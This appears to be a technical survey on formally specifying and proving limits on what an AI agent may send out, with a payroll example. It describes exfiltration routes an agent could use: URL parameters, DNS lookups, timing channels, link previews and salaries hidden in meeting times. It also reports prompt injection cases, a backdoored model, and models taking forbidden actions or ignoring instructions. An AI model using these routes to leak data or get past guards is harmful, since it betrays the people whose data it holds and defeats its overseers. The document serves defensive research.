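# Formal specification of what an AI agent may send out

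## What it means for an agent to leak data, and what a formal specification states

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it call tools and act in several steps. Companies give agents access to private data because the work requires it, and also let them send email, use the web and run code. Egress is any transfer of data out of the agent's environment. Exfiltration is egress to a recipient who has no right to the data, whether an attacker, a mistake or the model itself caused it. A formal specification defines what a system must or must not do, in a language with exact rules of meaning. If an operator can specify in such a language what an agent may send and to whom, it becomes possible to prove mathematically that the software around the agent lets nothing else through.

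Suppose a payroll assistant can read the salary table, send email, fetch web pages and run code, and its operator has one rule: "Salaries must not leave the company, except that the outside auditor may receive the payroll total." That rule would probably be enough for a new employee, but proving that the assistant follows it requires much more, starting with an account of how data moves through the agent.

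### The ways out

When someone asks the assistant a question about pay, it writes a database query, and the software around it adds the returned rows to the text that the language model reads next. From then on, anything the model writes may depend on the salaries. The model writes an action, the software carries it out and feeds back the result, and this repeats, perhaps dozens of times, before anyone sees an answer. With a plain chatbot, filtering the answer would be nearly enough. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of agent privacy, argue that agents remove this single checkpoint, since data can also leak in queries, tool inputs, stored memory and messages to other agents. *Silent Egress* (2026) reports network measurements showing that data left through tool calls, where a check on the agent's written output would have missed it.

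The most obvious way for an agent to leak data is to send a message, such as an email with the salary table pasted in, or to upload a file. It can also leak data less visibly through tool arguments, which are the values it fills in when it calls a tool. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists edited documents, updated customer records and generated images as ways to carry data out.

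When an agent fetches a web page, it also sends data, because the site receives the full address that the agent requested. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can get the model to request an address with private data added to the end, then read that data in the site's logs. Loading an embedded image is enough to leak the data, and the user may not notice.

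Name lookups can also leak data. Before a computer connects to a named site, it asks the domain name system (DNS) for the site's numerical address, and that query can reach a server run by the domain's owner. A program can therefore send the owner the number 84200 by looking up a made-up name that begins with "84200", even if a firewall blocks the connection that would have followed. Check Point's researchers found this route open in ChatGPT's code environment, according to the news summary *OpenAI patches ChatGPT flaw that smuggled data over DNS*. An assistant can also leak a salary through the timing of harmless requests. If it waits one second before a request to signal a 0 and two seconds to signal a 1, whoever receives the requests can read the salary bit by bit.

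### Why data gets out

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent reads, and the model obeys it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints an email from a 2025 attack on ChatGPT. The email is disguised as a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring and contains instructions for the assistant to take an employee's name and address from the HR mail and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in testing. OpenAI thinks spotting such a message is about as hard as spotting a lie, so designers should also limit what a successful manipulation can achieve.

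Agents often leak data when no attacker is involved. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 125 office tasks in which an agent had to pass on some of what it found and hold back the rest. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. The model with the lowest rate, DeepSeek-R1, also conveyed only about half of what the recipient needed, which makes its low rate less impressive. *ToolMinimize* (2026) found unnecessary personal data in more than 80% of older models' tool calls on everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office.

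Newer models do much better. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 12 models on office tasks where company records determine whether a request is permissible. On the forbidden requests, GPT 6 Astra took a prohibited action in about 1% of runs, Gemini 4 in about 2%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 4%. These rates are low, but perhaps not low enough to protect a payroll table.

A model may also violate instructions it has clearly received. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, published them elsewhere, and that the company's evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour. Tampering can produce the same outcome. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes a model whose weights contain a hidden routine that leaks data through name lookups.

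The cause of a leak matters for assigning blame and making repairs, but a proof should not depend on it. An injection filter does not stop an assistant from sending the auditor the whole table to be helpful, and a proof that assumes the model follows its instructions depends on the one part of the system that nobody knows how to verify. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) therefore treats the language model as a procedure with unknown contents that may return any action the software can represent. Its proofs hold whether the model is hijacked, careless or hostile. Because the surrounding software can never assume that the model is acting correctly, it has to refuse some emails that a careful assistant would have been right to send.

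### Lampson's confinement problem

This worst-case stance is more than fifty years old. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else wrote, and who wants to be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson observed that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves no evidence. He wanted to confine "an arbitrary program", and he accepted that under confinement no program would leak but some useful ones would stop working.

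In Lampson's examples, a program can leak data by writing it to a file that the program's owner later opens, or by encoding it in the bill for its services. It can open and close a file to send one bit at a time to another program that checks whether the file is in use. It can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that an observer can read the data from the slowdowns. Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels (the bill) and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information. For the payroll assistant, a shared folder is storage, the auditor's email is a legitimate channel, and the pauses between web requests are a covert channel.

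The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program. Lampson called it impractical, and an assistant under that rule could not even read the salary table. He also allowed calls to programs that are themselves confined or that the customer trusts, especially the supervisor, the core of the operating system. The supervisor must then block every channel, and he doubted that any rigorous method would find them all. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed "masking", under which the customer, not the confined program, determines what goes into them. In the payroll case, ordinary trusted software would add up the salaries and write the auditor's email, and the assistant would only trigger it. The assistant's choice of when to trigger it would still reveal a little information, and Lampson mentioned capping the capacity of such channels as an easier alternative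 to closing them.

The program Lampson considered in 1973 needed to communicate only with its caller, whereas people deploy agents largely to write to outsiders. The legitimate channel, the email the assistant is supposed to send, is therefore the hardest to control.

### Four undefined words

A machine can enforce the operator's rule only if "salaries" is defined precisely. The word presumably covers the figures in the salary column, but the rule doesn't specify whether it also covers a pay band, a percentage rise, or the statement that one named colleague earns more than another. Averages can also disclose salaries, since the average for a department with one member is that person's salary.

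"Leave" is even harder to define. If the company rents its language model from an outside provider, the salaries left as soon as the software sent them to the model. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, treat the use of a hosted service as a disclosure that needs its own permission, and they stress that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. The operator very likely has a contract with the provider and does not mean to forbid this disclosure, so the specification has to include an exception for it. The specification also has to state whether data revealed through a name lookup or a pause counts as having left.

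"Company" refers to a legal entity, but software handles only addresses, accounts and machines. A contractor may have a company mailbox. An employee's mailbox may forward everything to a private account, so an internal email leaves the company without the assistant doing anything unusual. The rule also does not specify whether the auditor who may "receive" the total is a person, a firm or an email address, or whether the auditor may have it once a year or every hour. People also change jobs, and Zhou and Zhang point out that a changed contact or a withdrawn approval can invalidate a message already waiting in the queue.

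Fu and colleagues use a checklist from Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. The checklist covers the data subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of data and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the data may pass. The auditor exception specifies the first four, at least roughly, but has no transmission principle.

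### What a proof covers

A much smaller rule shows the machinery. Suppose the assistant can only send email, and a short piece of software, the gate, handles every attempt. The gate holds a fixed list L of addresses. When the language model produces the action Send(to, body), the gate sends the mail if the address "to" is on L, and otherwise does nothing. The specification is:

*In every run, at every step, if the gate emits Mail(to, body), then to ∈ L.*

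Mail(to, body) is a boundary event, which represents an effect that people outside can see. The formal model, which is separate from the language model, describes the gate as a list L, a set of possible actions and a rule for responding to them. The proof is by induction. Before the first step no mail has gone out, so the property holds. Suppose it has held so far and the language model then produces an arbitrary action. If the address is on L, the resulting mail satisfies the property; if it is not, no mail results. L never changes, so the property still holds after this step, and therefore holds in runs of any length.

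The argument holds only if every email passes through the gate, nobody edits L during a run, and the mail server delivers to the address it receives. The first condition is a special case of effect exclusivity, the assumption that every external effect passes through the checked interface. The gate is a reference monitor if it checks every relevant action, nothing can bypass or alter it, and it is small enough to analyse. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to apply to the running system. Moon and Varshney's list includes the policy itself, the match between modelled events and real effects, the proof checker and compiler, and a small piece of code that passes the model's actions to the gate. It does not include the language model, its prompts or its training.

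They did this for PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal agent framework. The policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, call only tools on an allowlist (a list of permitted tools), and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified each path in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. PocketFlow's interface has only four kinds of action, and a commercial framework would need many more cases.

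Testing gives weaker evidence than the induction above, which covers every action in every order. A thousand runs without a leak are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a leak rate of about 0.3%, or thirty leaks a day at ten thousand runs a day. That figure holds only for inputs like the ones in the test, and an attacker chooses the inputs. Results also depend on the test conditions. In one of Zhao and Lin's experiments, which used six models, four took a forbidden action at most once in 84 runs when the records showed that permission was lacking. When the researchers removed the records needed to tell whether the action was permitted, all six went ahead at least once on a task that depended on a running cross-border total.

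The theorem is narrow, though. If the auditor's address is on L, the assistant can email the auditor every salary in the company and the theorem still holds. This is a specification gap, a difference between the proved property and what the people concerned meant.

### A place on the research agenda

Proofs of this kind have started to appear in lists of what the field should fund. *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda that Gekker, Steratore and colleagues published in July 2026, ranks "formal verification of security properties" ninth in importance. Its twelve authors come from the AI security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND, the start-up Watertight AI, Palo Alto Networks, Prometheus, Redwood Research and the Hoover Institution.

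The ranking comes from a small group. Five scoping interviews fed a preliminary list of 60 projects, and 14 workshop participants (seven from industry, four from government, three from civil society) added to it and scored importance from 1 to 5. The ranking converts those scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so the result depends mostly on how many people gave a 5. Formal verification averaged 35.20, the same as ten raters giving three 5s, five 4s and two 3s. It ranked tenth, then rose to ninth when two items on information sharing were merged. It did not make the separate top ten for cost-effectiveness.

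The participants also scored it under another name, "Provable prevention of capabilities", with an AI system's self-exfiltration as the example. Their votes are decent evidence that some experienced people want provable limits on what AI systems can do. We can infer rather little from them about payroll data, and the exact rank deserves no weight.

The authors disclose commercial interests. Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI laboratories. Lahav and Nevo co-founded it and hold equity. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop. Everett Smith, who did his share of the work while at RAND, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes oversight tools for agents. The authors list formal verification among the recommendations close to that firm's products. RAND had reviewers without a financial stake examine whether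 the method or recommendations favoured these interests.

Gekker and colleagues propose projects that include "data exfiltration bounds", verified network infrastructure that would guarantee that a machine, a process or an agent cannot upload more than a set amount of data to outside networks. They think such work is becoming affordable because AI coding agents can do much of the work of producing verified software. A bound of this kind limits the amount of data sent, regardless of its content. It is therefore much better suited to preventing the theft of a large model's weights, which run to many gigabytes, than to the payroll case, where the salaries of five hundred people fit in a few kilobytes.

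## Rules over the actions an agent takes

The gate with its address list enforces a rule about actions. It checks each action the assistant attempts, including the arguments, but not what the assistant has read. Such rules are the easiest to enforce because software can check each action just before carrying it out. Some requirements can't be expressed as rules of this kind, and theorists worked out which ones can long before anyone built agents.

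### What a monitor can enforce

Suppose we record each thing the assistant does as an event, such as reading the salary table, fetching a page or sending an email. A run is a sequence of events. A property is a set of runs, namely the acceptable ones, and a system has the property if all its possible runs are in the set.

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) called a property that forbids something a safety property. If a run breaks a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and no later event can undo the violation. Formally, P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is a number i such that every run that begins with the first i events of σ is also outside P.

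"No email goes to an outside address" is a safety property, because nothing that happens later can unsend an email. "The auditor eventually receives the payroll total" is instead what Alpern and Schneider call a liveness property, meaning that any finite beginning can still continue into an acceptable run. No matter how long the assistant has waited, it can still send the total later.

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let P* be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every run except those in P* but not in P. The intersection of P* and L is then P. To see that L is a liveness property, suppose some finite beginning of a run had no continuation in L. All its continuations would then be in P* but not in P, and deleting them from P* would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, contradicting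 the definition of P*. An operator who wants the auditor to get the total (liveness) and nothing else to leave (safety) is therefore asking for two separable things, and needs different means for each.

Fifteen years later, Schneider asked in *Enforceable Security Policies* which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a run step by step and halts it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor observes only the current run, so it must judge each run on its own. It cannot observe future steps, so it cannot allow a bad beginning on the chance that later steps will make up for it. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Only safety properties meet all three conditions. The result is essentially the same for a gate that refuses one email and lets the assistant try something else instead of shutting it down.

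A monitor that can only block actions still cannot enforce some safety properties. "The auditor must have the total by noon on Friday" is a safety property, because once noon passes without the email, nothing later in the run can undo the violation. But the monitor cannot prevent that violation by blocking actions, because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider's own example is a maximum waiting time for a shared resource. A monitor that could send the total itself on Thursday would meet the deadline, but it would then be doing the assistant's job.

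### Two versions of the payroll rule

The operator's sentence about salaries can become at least two different safety properties. Let C be the set of company addresses and Out the set of events that send anything outside the company. Then the address rule is:

*For every i, if the i-th event is Mail(to, body), then to ∈ C.*

And the reading rule is:

*For all i < j, if the i-th event is ReadSalaries, then the j-th event is not in Out.*

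The address rule needs no memory, and the induction for the gate's list L proves it with C in place of L. The reading rule needs one bit of memory. Schneider's first example is nearly the same rule, no sending after a file has been read, which he draws as a two-state machine. The machine starts in "nothing read". A read moves it to "read", where it stays. That state has no transition for a send, so the monitor blocks the send.

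The proof by induction must now also show that the bit is 1 whenever a salary read has occurred. Each step is then easy, because the gate refuses everything in Out if the bit is 1, and if the bit is 0, no read has happened and a send doesn't break the rule. Without this extra fact the induction step fails, because the rule doesn't mention the bit. The rule combined with the extra fact is called an inductive invariant, and finding one is often a large part of the work in a proof.

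The address rule allows the assistant to email the whole salary table to every employee, and it doesn't restrict web requests at all. The reading rule covers every way of sending data out, but after one question about pay the assistant can't use the web for the rest of the session. If the bit resets with each session, the assistant can save salaries in its notes on Monday and send them out on Tuesday. Both rules block the auditor's total.

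The reading rule also depends on what counts as a read and what counts as a send. Schneider warned that a system may have many ways to send messages, some well hidden, and that the definition of a send has to include them all. In the payroll case, Out has to contain web fetches, image loads and name lookups, and ReadSalaries has to cover a search of the HR mailbox that turns up last year's pay letters. If an outside provider hosts the language model, the operator also has to exempt calls to the model, or the rule would stop the assistant before it could answer the question.

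An operator can enforce several safety properties at once by running their monitors side by side, because blocking additional actions never breaks a safety property. A monitor that blocks every action therefore satisfies every safety property, so a proof of safety gives no evidence that the assistant is still useful.

### Cedar and its solver

A company with hundreds of tools needs a language for writing such rules. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes the use of Cedar, an open-source language for authorization rules. In AWS's product a gateway stands between the agent and its tools and refuses every call by default. A "permit" rule opens an exception, and a "forbid" rule overrides any permit. The order of the rules makes no difference. For an assistant that may only send email, the address rule could look like this:

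```
permit (principal,
        action == AgentCore::Action::"SendEmail",
        resource)
when { context.input.to like "*@example.com" };
```

The star matches any text, so if the mail tool accepts several addresses separated by commas, a "to" field that lists an outsider first and a colleague second would also pass. The effect of even a one-line rule therefore depends on how the tool parses its arguments.

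It also matters where a rule gets its facts. Some come from the user's signed login token, which the language model can't alter, and others from the tool call, which the model writes. Checking the "to" field is worthwhile even though the model fills it in, because the mail tool delivers to whatever address the field contains. A rule that allowed any call with "audit" in its "purpose" field would be worthless, because the model could put "audit" there for any call.

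Cedar has no loops and keeps no state. Its decision depends only on the request, which keeps evaluation fast and predictable. But Cedar cannot express the reading rule by itself, because the same email is acceptable before the read and forbidden after it. Other software could record in a bit whether the read has happened and attach that bit to each request. Cedar would then test the bit correctly, but a proof would also have to cover the software that sets it.

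In exchange, these limits make the rules easy to analyse. AWS's analysis tool translates a set of rules into a formula, Allow(r), that is true for exactly the requests r that the rules let through. The tool can then answer questions about the rules using a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that there are none.

In one of AWS's examples, a refund rule requires the customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". The solver finds that no request can satisfy it, and the rule's writer presumably meant "or". Another rule allows a discount if the order quantity is at least 100 or below 100, so it allows every discount. In a third example, each rule makes sense alone, but the rule permitting gold customers' refunds under $100 has no effect because another rule forbids all their refunds under $500.

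The solver can also compare an old set of rules with a new one by looking for a request r such that Allow_new(r) is true and Allow_old(r) is false. In an AWS example, an added condition makes a discount rule more permissive. The rule has an exception for limited-edition products, and the new condition limits that exception to orders of more than 200 items. The new rule therefore allows an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused.

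When a solver finds no such request, the result covers all possible requests. For the payroll assistant, the solver would look for a request that sends email, satisfies Allow(r) and has a recipient outside C. If none exists, the address rule follows from the policy, however many permits and forbids interact. This is a proof, but only about the policy's decisions. AWS says organisations need "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended", but the solver can only compare one formula with another, so it cannot check a policy against intentions that nobody has written as a formula.

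### Rules that remember

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a guard whose rules can refer to earlier events. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. ONCE means that a matching event happened at some earlier time, PREVIOUS refers to the last relevant event, and SINCE means that a condition has held continuously since some event. The reading rule becomes a requirement on every tool that can send something outside:

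*not ONCE ReadSalaries*

A milder version, "(not ReadSalaries) SINCE Reset", allows outside sends again once the operator has wiped the assistant's memory, provided the start of the session counts as a reset. An author can also limit a rule to events from the same user, conversation or resource. This suits a rule such as "look at this order before changing it", but limiting the reading rule to one conversation would bring back the problem of the saved notes.

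LeanGuard allows a call if at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no applicable forbid holds, and no rule failed to evaluate. The last condition matters when, for example, a rule forbids email to outsiders and the recipient field is malformed. If the software treated "the recipient is an outsider" as false whenever it couldn't tell, the forbid would not apply and the email would go out. LeanGuard distinguishes "false" from "could not evaluate" and refuses the call.

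Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of their rules in temporal logic, a logic for statements about when things happen. They kept this definition separate from the code that makes the decision, then proved that the two agree for every possible history. Lean checks the proofs once, when someone builds the policy, so individual calls need no new proof. The guarantee assumes that the guard receives accurate facts about the environment and that every consequential call passes through it.

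They tested five fairly small Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks. Without the guard, the models carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. With it they carried out none, as the construction guarantees. But task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the guard only refused calls, and to 70.9% when it also showed the model which rule had failed. The second drop is small enough to be due to chance.

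On a second benchmark, made of deliberate attacks, the guard cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%. The success rate of legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mostly because the test configuration granted no permission to change anything. In the telecom tasks, which rarely need such permission, legitimate success stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The guard's effect on legitimate tasks therefore depends heavily on whether the permitted actions match what the tasks require.

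Neither version of the payroll rule lets the auditor have the total. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) offers a language that comes much closer to expressing the operator's sentence. In its main example, an agent may take the public fields of a private report, look up Alice's address, and send her those fields once. For the payroll rule, we can replace the report with the salary table, the public fields with the payroll total, and Alice with the auditor.

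The policy would then contain four restrictions that the earlier rules lack. It would accept the auditor's address only from one specified directory lookup, not from a planted email. It would require the body of the email to be a result of the summing tool, and it would allow only one send. It would also attach a secrecy label to each value, and only a designated tool, such as the summing tool, could lower that label.

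The agent refers to stored values by identifiers called handles, and the software retrieves the values itself, so the agent can't present the table as the total. The permission is used up before the mail tool runs and isn't restored if the send fails, because an email reported as failed may still have reached the auditor.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues point out a gap in their own example. The requirement on the body fixes which tool produced it but not what went into that tool, so in the payroll case the assistant could ask for the "total" of a single employee's pay and send that. A second rule can require the summing tool's input to come from the salary read, but the read would also have to return the whole table and not a chosen row.

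Oddly, widening a permission that runs out can also block an action that used to be allowed. Suppose an agent's first permission lets it delete file B once, its second lets it delete file A once, and the software uses the first permission that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. If someone extends the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can delete A again but can't delete B.

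Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues proved conditions under which a change preserves every sequence of calls that used to work. On 51 changes that they wrote themselves, their checks certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that did not. Preserving the old sequences does not show that a change is safe. For example, raising the limit on sends from one to two preserves them all but also allows a second email.

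They also ran agents under attack, using an earlier version of the policy that had no rule about the origin of the body. Without a guard, a Qwen model sent the raw report in 15 of 20 runs and a Hermes model in 1 of 20. With a guard, neither did. The attacks also disrupted the agents' work, and Qwen finished the task in only 5 of 20 runs and Hermes in 10 of 20, with or without the guard. In separate tests with newer Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those tests couldn't show any benefit from one.

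### Proving the framework correct

LeanGuard's and Agenra's proofs are about the component that makes decisions. Moon and Varshney instead prove a property of the framework, the software that takes an action from the language model and carries it out. Their method, containment verification, centres on a general theorem, and the reading rule illustrates how it works.

In Dafny, the language model is a procedure with no body that returns a value of type Action, so Dafny has to check the rest of the program for every value the type allows. The model can choose any action in the type, with any arguments and in any order, but nothing else. Ordinary code has to convert the model's raw text into a value of this type, and the proof assumes that the code does so correctly.

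The rule takes the form of a predicate, a statement that is true or false of each step:

*Π(s, a, e, s′)*

Here s is the state before the step, a the action that the model requested, e the event that the framework produced, and s′ the state afterwards. For the reading rule, let the state contain the bit "read". Then Π could require all of the following:

- if e is in Out, then read = 0 in s;
- if e is ReadSalaries, then read = 1 in s′;
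- if read = 1 in s, then read = 1 in s′.

Π has to include the next state because of the second and third lines. The action a is useful for stating other requirements, such as that the framework mails the text the model requested to the address the model gave. When the framework refuses an action, it produces an event that stands for "no effect". Π therefore restricts what the framework does as well as what it writes in its log.

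A real framework is too detailed for anyone to see at a glance that it satisfies Π. The proof therefore uses two machines. The abstract machine M is simple, and for the reading rule it might store only the bit. The concrete machine I models the implementation and might store a complete log of tool calls. Each machine has its own version of the rule, Π_M and Π_I.

To connect them, one defines when their states match (M's bit is 1 exactly when I's log contains a salary read) and when their events match (M's "something went out" matches any particular outside email or web request in I). I refines M if three conditions hold:

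- **R1:** The starting states match. Here the bit is 0 and the log is empty.
- **R2:** Whenever the states match and I takes a step in response to an action a, M can take a step in response to the same a, such that the events match and the new states match.
- **R3:** For every such pair of steps, if M's step satisfies Π_M, then I's step satisfies Π_I.

By the theorem, if M satisfies Π_M for every possible sequence of actions and I refines M, then every step of every run of I satisfies Π_I, whichever model chooses the actions.

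The proof starts with an arbitrary run of I. By R1, M has a matching starting state. Applying R2 to each step in turn gives a run of M with exactly the same actions. This run is safe because M is safe for every sequence of actions. By R3, applied at each step, the run of I is safe too. The proof never uses the model's reasons for choosing an action.

R2 requires M to be able to match whatever I does, but it does not require I to do everything that M could. If M may refuse any action, an implementation that refuses everything also satisfies R2, so a machine-checked proof of R2 does not rule out the useless gate described earlier.

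For PocketFlow, Dafny checked these conditions within seconds and then translated the verified program into Python. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. The human labour such proofs require, which used to be the main objection to them, may therefore be much less of an obstacle. So far, Moon and Varshney have applied the method only to two small example agents, and they name interfaces with dozens of actions as the next test.

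The limits they proved, on files, tools and steps, are also much weaker than the payroll rule, because they place no condition on recipients. If the list of permitted tools includes email, the assistant can email anyone. The formal limit on files only requires each path to start with the name of the permitted folder, so it allows "/work/../payroll/salaries.csv", which starts with "/work" but leads to a different folder. Other code would have to resolve such paths before the check.

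### Why a shell action empties the guarantee

Suppose the payroll assistant can also run code through the action Shell(command), which passes any text to the computer's command line. The framework then produces the event Run(command), and Π can inspect the command's text. But the command may start a program that opens network connections, looks up names and sends email, and none of these effects appears as an event in the model.

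Filtering the text of commands doesn't help much. A rule could block commands that contain a web address, but the assistant can save a script with the address split into pieces, then run it with "python report.py". To judge that second command, the monitor would have to know what the script does, and no procedure can determine that for every program.

The theorem still guarantees that every Run event satisfies Π, but a Run event can stand for almost anything. Moon and Varshney conclude that the guarantee's strength depends on how narrow the menu is, and that with a general shell it can be no stronger than whatever confines the shell.

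One option is to refuse such commands, as LeanGuard does in its attack benchmark because it can't determine their effects. Alternatively, the operator can count every Run event as a member of Out, but then the assistant can't run code after it has read salaries, and a payroll assistant needs to do arithmetic on them. A more practical option is to run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without network access. The guarantee then depends mainly on the sandbox having no exits, which is a property of the network and the operating system, and the action rule contributes little to it.

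### Checking a whole program first

Software can check a complete program before any of it runs, instead of checking actions one at a time. Schneider describes an early form, proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys the policy. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the receiver needs to trust only a small proof checker, not the program's author.

For an agent, the language model would write a program for the entire task, and a separate checker would run it only after proving that all its possible runs obey the rules. One can think of the two parts as a creative component and a boring one. The creative component has to be useful, and may be brilliant, careless or hostile. The boring component only has to decide whether a given program is acceptable. For the auditor's email, the program might be two lines long:

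```
total = sum(read_salary_table())
send_email(auditor, total)
```

The checker can determine from the text that the second line sends the sum of the whole table. A monitor that inspects only the finished email can't determine whether a number in it is the company's total or two colleagues' salaries written one after the other. Agenra recovers part of this information by recording which tool produced each value, but it has to do so during the run.

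Checking a program before it runs also avoids stopping it halfway. A monitor may let the assistant update forty personnel records and then block the forty-first, whereas a checker rejects the program before it changes any.

This approach requires the model to write programs that are simple and well annotated enough for the checker to analyse. The checker will still reject some harmless programs because it can't find a proof. A hostile model can't get around the checker by writing programs that are too hard to analyse, because those programs don't run, but the user gets no work done either.

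Planning everything in advance is also often impractical, because an assistant may have to read an email before it can know what to do with it. The program can call the language model again at that point, but the checker then has to assume that the model may return anything, as Moon and Varshney do. If the checker is itself a language model that gives its opinion of the program, that opinion is not a proof.

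### Permitted messages that contain the secret

Invariant Labs' *Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024) describes a leak in which every action looks harmless. A user asks an agent to read customer feedback in a spreadsheet and send a summary to the user's own Slack account. A prompt injection in one of the comments makes the agent include a link whose address contains private data. The agent sends the message to the correct recipient, but Slack automatically fetches the link to show a preview, and the attacker's server receives the data. Invariant Labs found this weakness in two widely used agent systems, and their providers fixed it.

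An action rule can prevent this leak. Invariant Labs' rule forbids an agent that has read a document from sending Slack messages with previews switched on. But somebody first has to realise that a preview can send data, and then add previews to the definition of a send.

A message can also carry the secret in its text. Sankar and colleagues found that attacks whose harm lay entirely in the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with a guard that checks tool calls, compared with 41.0% without it. These attacks didn't need a forbidden tool call.

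Rules can also inspect the text an agent sends. One of Invariant Labs' examples stops an agent from publishing a file that contains what looks like a secret key, beginning with "sk-". This rule catches accidental leaks but misses a key that the agent has written backwards. A rule that searches emails for salaries has the same weakness. If a colleague earns 84,200, the assistant can reveal the first three digits to an approved supplier by writing, "Could we meet at 8:42?"

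Inspecting that email can't settle whether it leaks the salary, because the meeting may really be at 8:42. The email leaks the salary if the assistant would have proposed 9:15 had the salary been 91,500, but not if it would still have proposed 8:42. Schneider used this dependence on other possible runs to show that the absence of information flow is not a property of single runs, so no monitor of the kind he studied can enforce exactly that requirement. Such a monitor can only enforce something stricter, such as the reading rule, which stops the leak by forbidding the email whatever it says.

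## Rules over the information that outputs carry

The 8:42 email leaks a salary only if a different salary would have changed it. Noninterference turns that test into a definition. Suppose the assistant runs twice with the same requests, emails and web pages but with two different salary tables. If outsiders observe the same thing both times, and this holds for every pair of tables, the salaries do not interfere with what outsiders observe. Let s and s′ be salary tables, x everything else the assistant receives, and Out(s, x) everything outsiders can observe. The requirement is then:

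*For all s, s′ and x, Out(s, x) = Out(s′, x).*

Goguen and Meseguer introduced the idea in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) for computers with many users. In their version, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees.

The definition covers a salary however a message encodes it. An email that writes the figure backwards, gives it as a pay band or encodes it as a meeting time breaks the rule, because a different salary table would have produced a different email. This settles what counts as "salaries", which the operator's sentence left open, but what counts as leaving still depends on what somebody includes in Out.

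The rule is also stricter than the operator wants. Raising anyone's salary changes the payroll total, so the auditor's email breaks the rule. Allowing the email requires a separate rule about authorised release, called declassification.

### A requirement on pairs of runs

Noninterference cannot be defined as a set of acceptable runs, as the properties in the previous section can. For example, three assistants might each know one colleague's salary and propose a meeting time. The first always writes 8:42, and the second always writes 9:15. The third writes 8:42 if the salary is 84,200 and 9:15 otherwise, so only the third leaks information about the salary. But every run of the third is also a possible run of the first or the second, so any set that includes all the runs of the two harmless assistants also includes all the runs of the third.

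Clarkson and Schneider called requirements of this kind hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, where each inner set contains every run that one acceptable system could produce. Noninterference is one of the simpler hyperproperties because two runs are always enough to show a violation.

If a run contains a salary of 84,200 and an email proposing 8:42, a monitor cannot determine from that run whether it is observing the first assistant or the third.

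### Models that choose at random

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same inputs can lead to different emails. The definition above would then condemn an assistant that had never looked at the salaries. The usual repair is to compare probabilities:

*For all s, s′ and x, and every observation o, Pr[Out(s, x) = o] = Pr[Out(s′, x) = o].*

An assistant that proposes 8:42 in a fifth of its runs, whatever the table contains, satisfies this rule. If it proposes 8:42 in a fifth of runs with one table and a tenth of runs with another, it leaks information about the table, although comparing any two individual runs would not reveal the leak.

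Some runs never finish, and most practical systems make an allowance for them. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, proved a "termination-insensitive" form of probabilistic noninterference for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Under this form the salaries may affect whether a run finishes, but nothing else. Let p(o) and p′(o) be the probabilities of a final result o with the two tables. Each set may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance of never finishing. The two sets are compatible if some third set of probabilities, which also adds up to at most 1, is at least as large as both for every result. That is the same as requiring:

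*The sum over all o of max(p(o), p′(o)) is at most 1.*

Suppose the assistant answers "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each under the first table. Under the second, it answers "yes" with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes. The probability of "no" under the first table plus the probability of "yes" under the second is 1, so the two tables are compatible, because the answers would have the same probabilities under both if every unfinished run had ended in "no". If "yes" had probability 0.7 under the second table, the sum would be 1.2, and the probabilities would differ however the unfinished runs ended. When every run finishes, the condition requires each answer to have the same probability under both tables.

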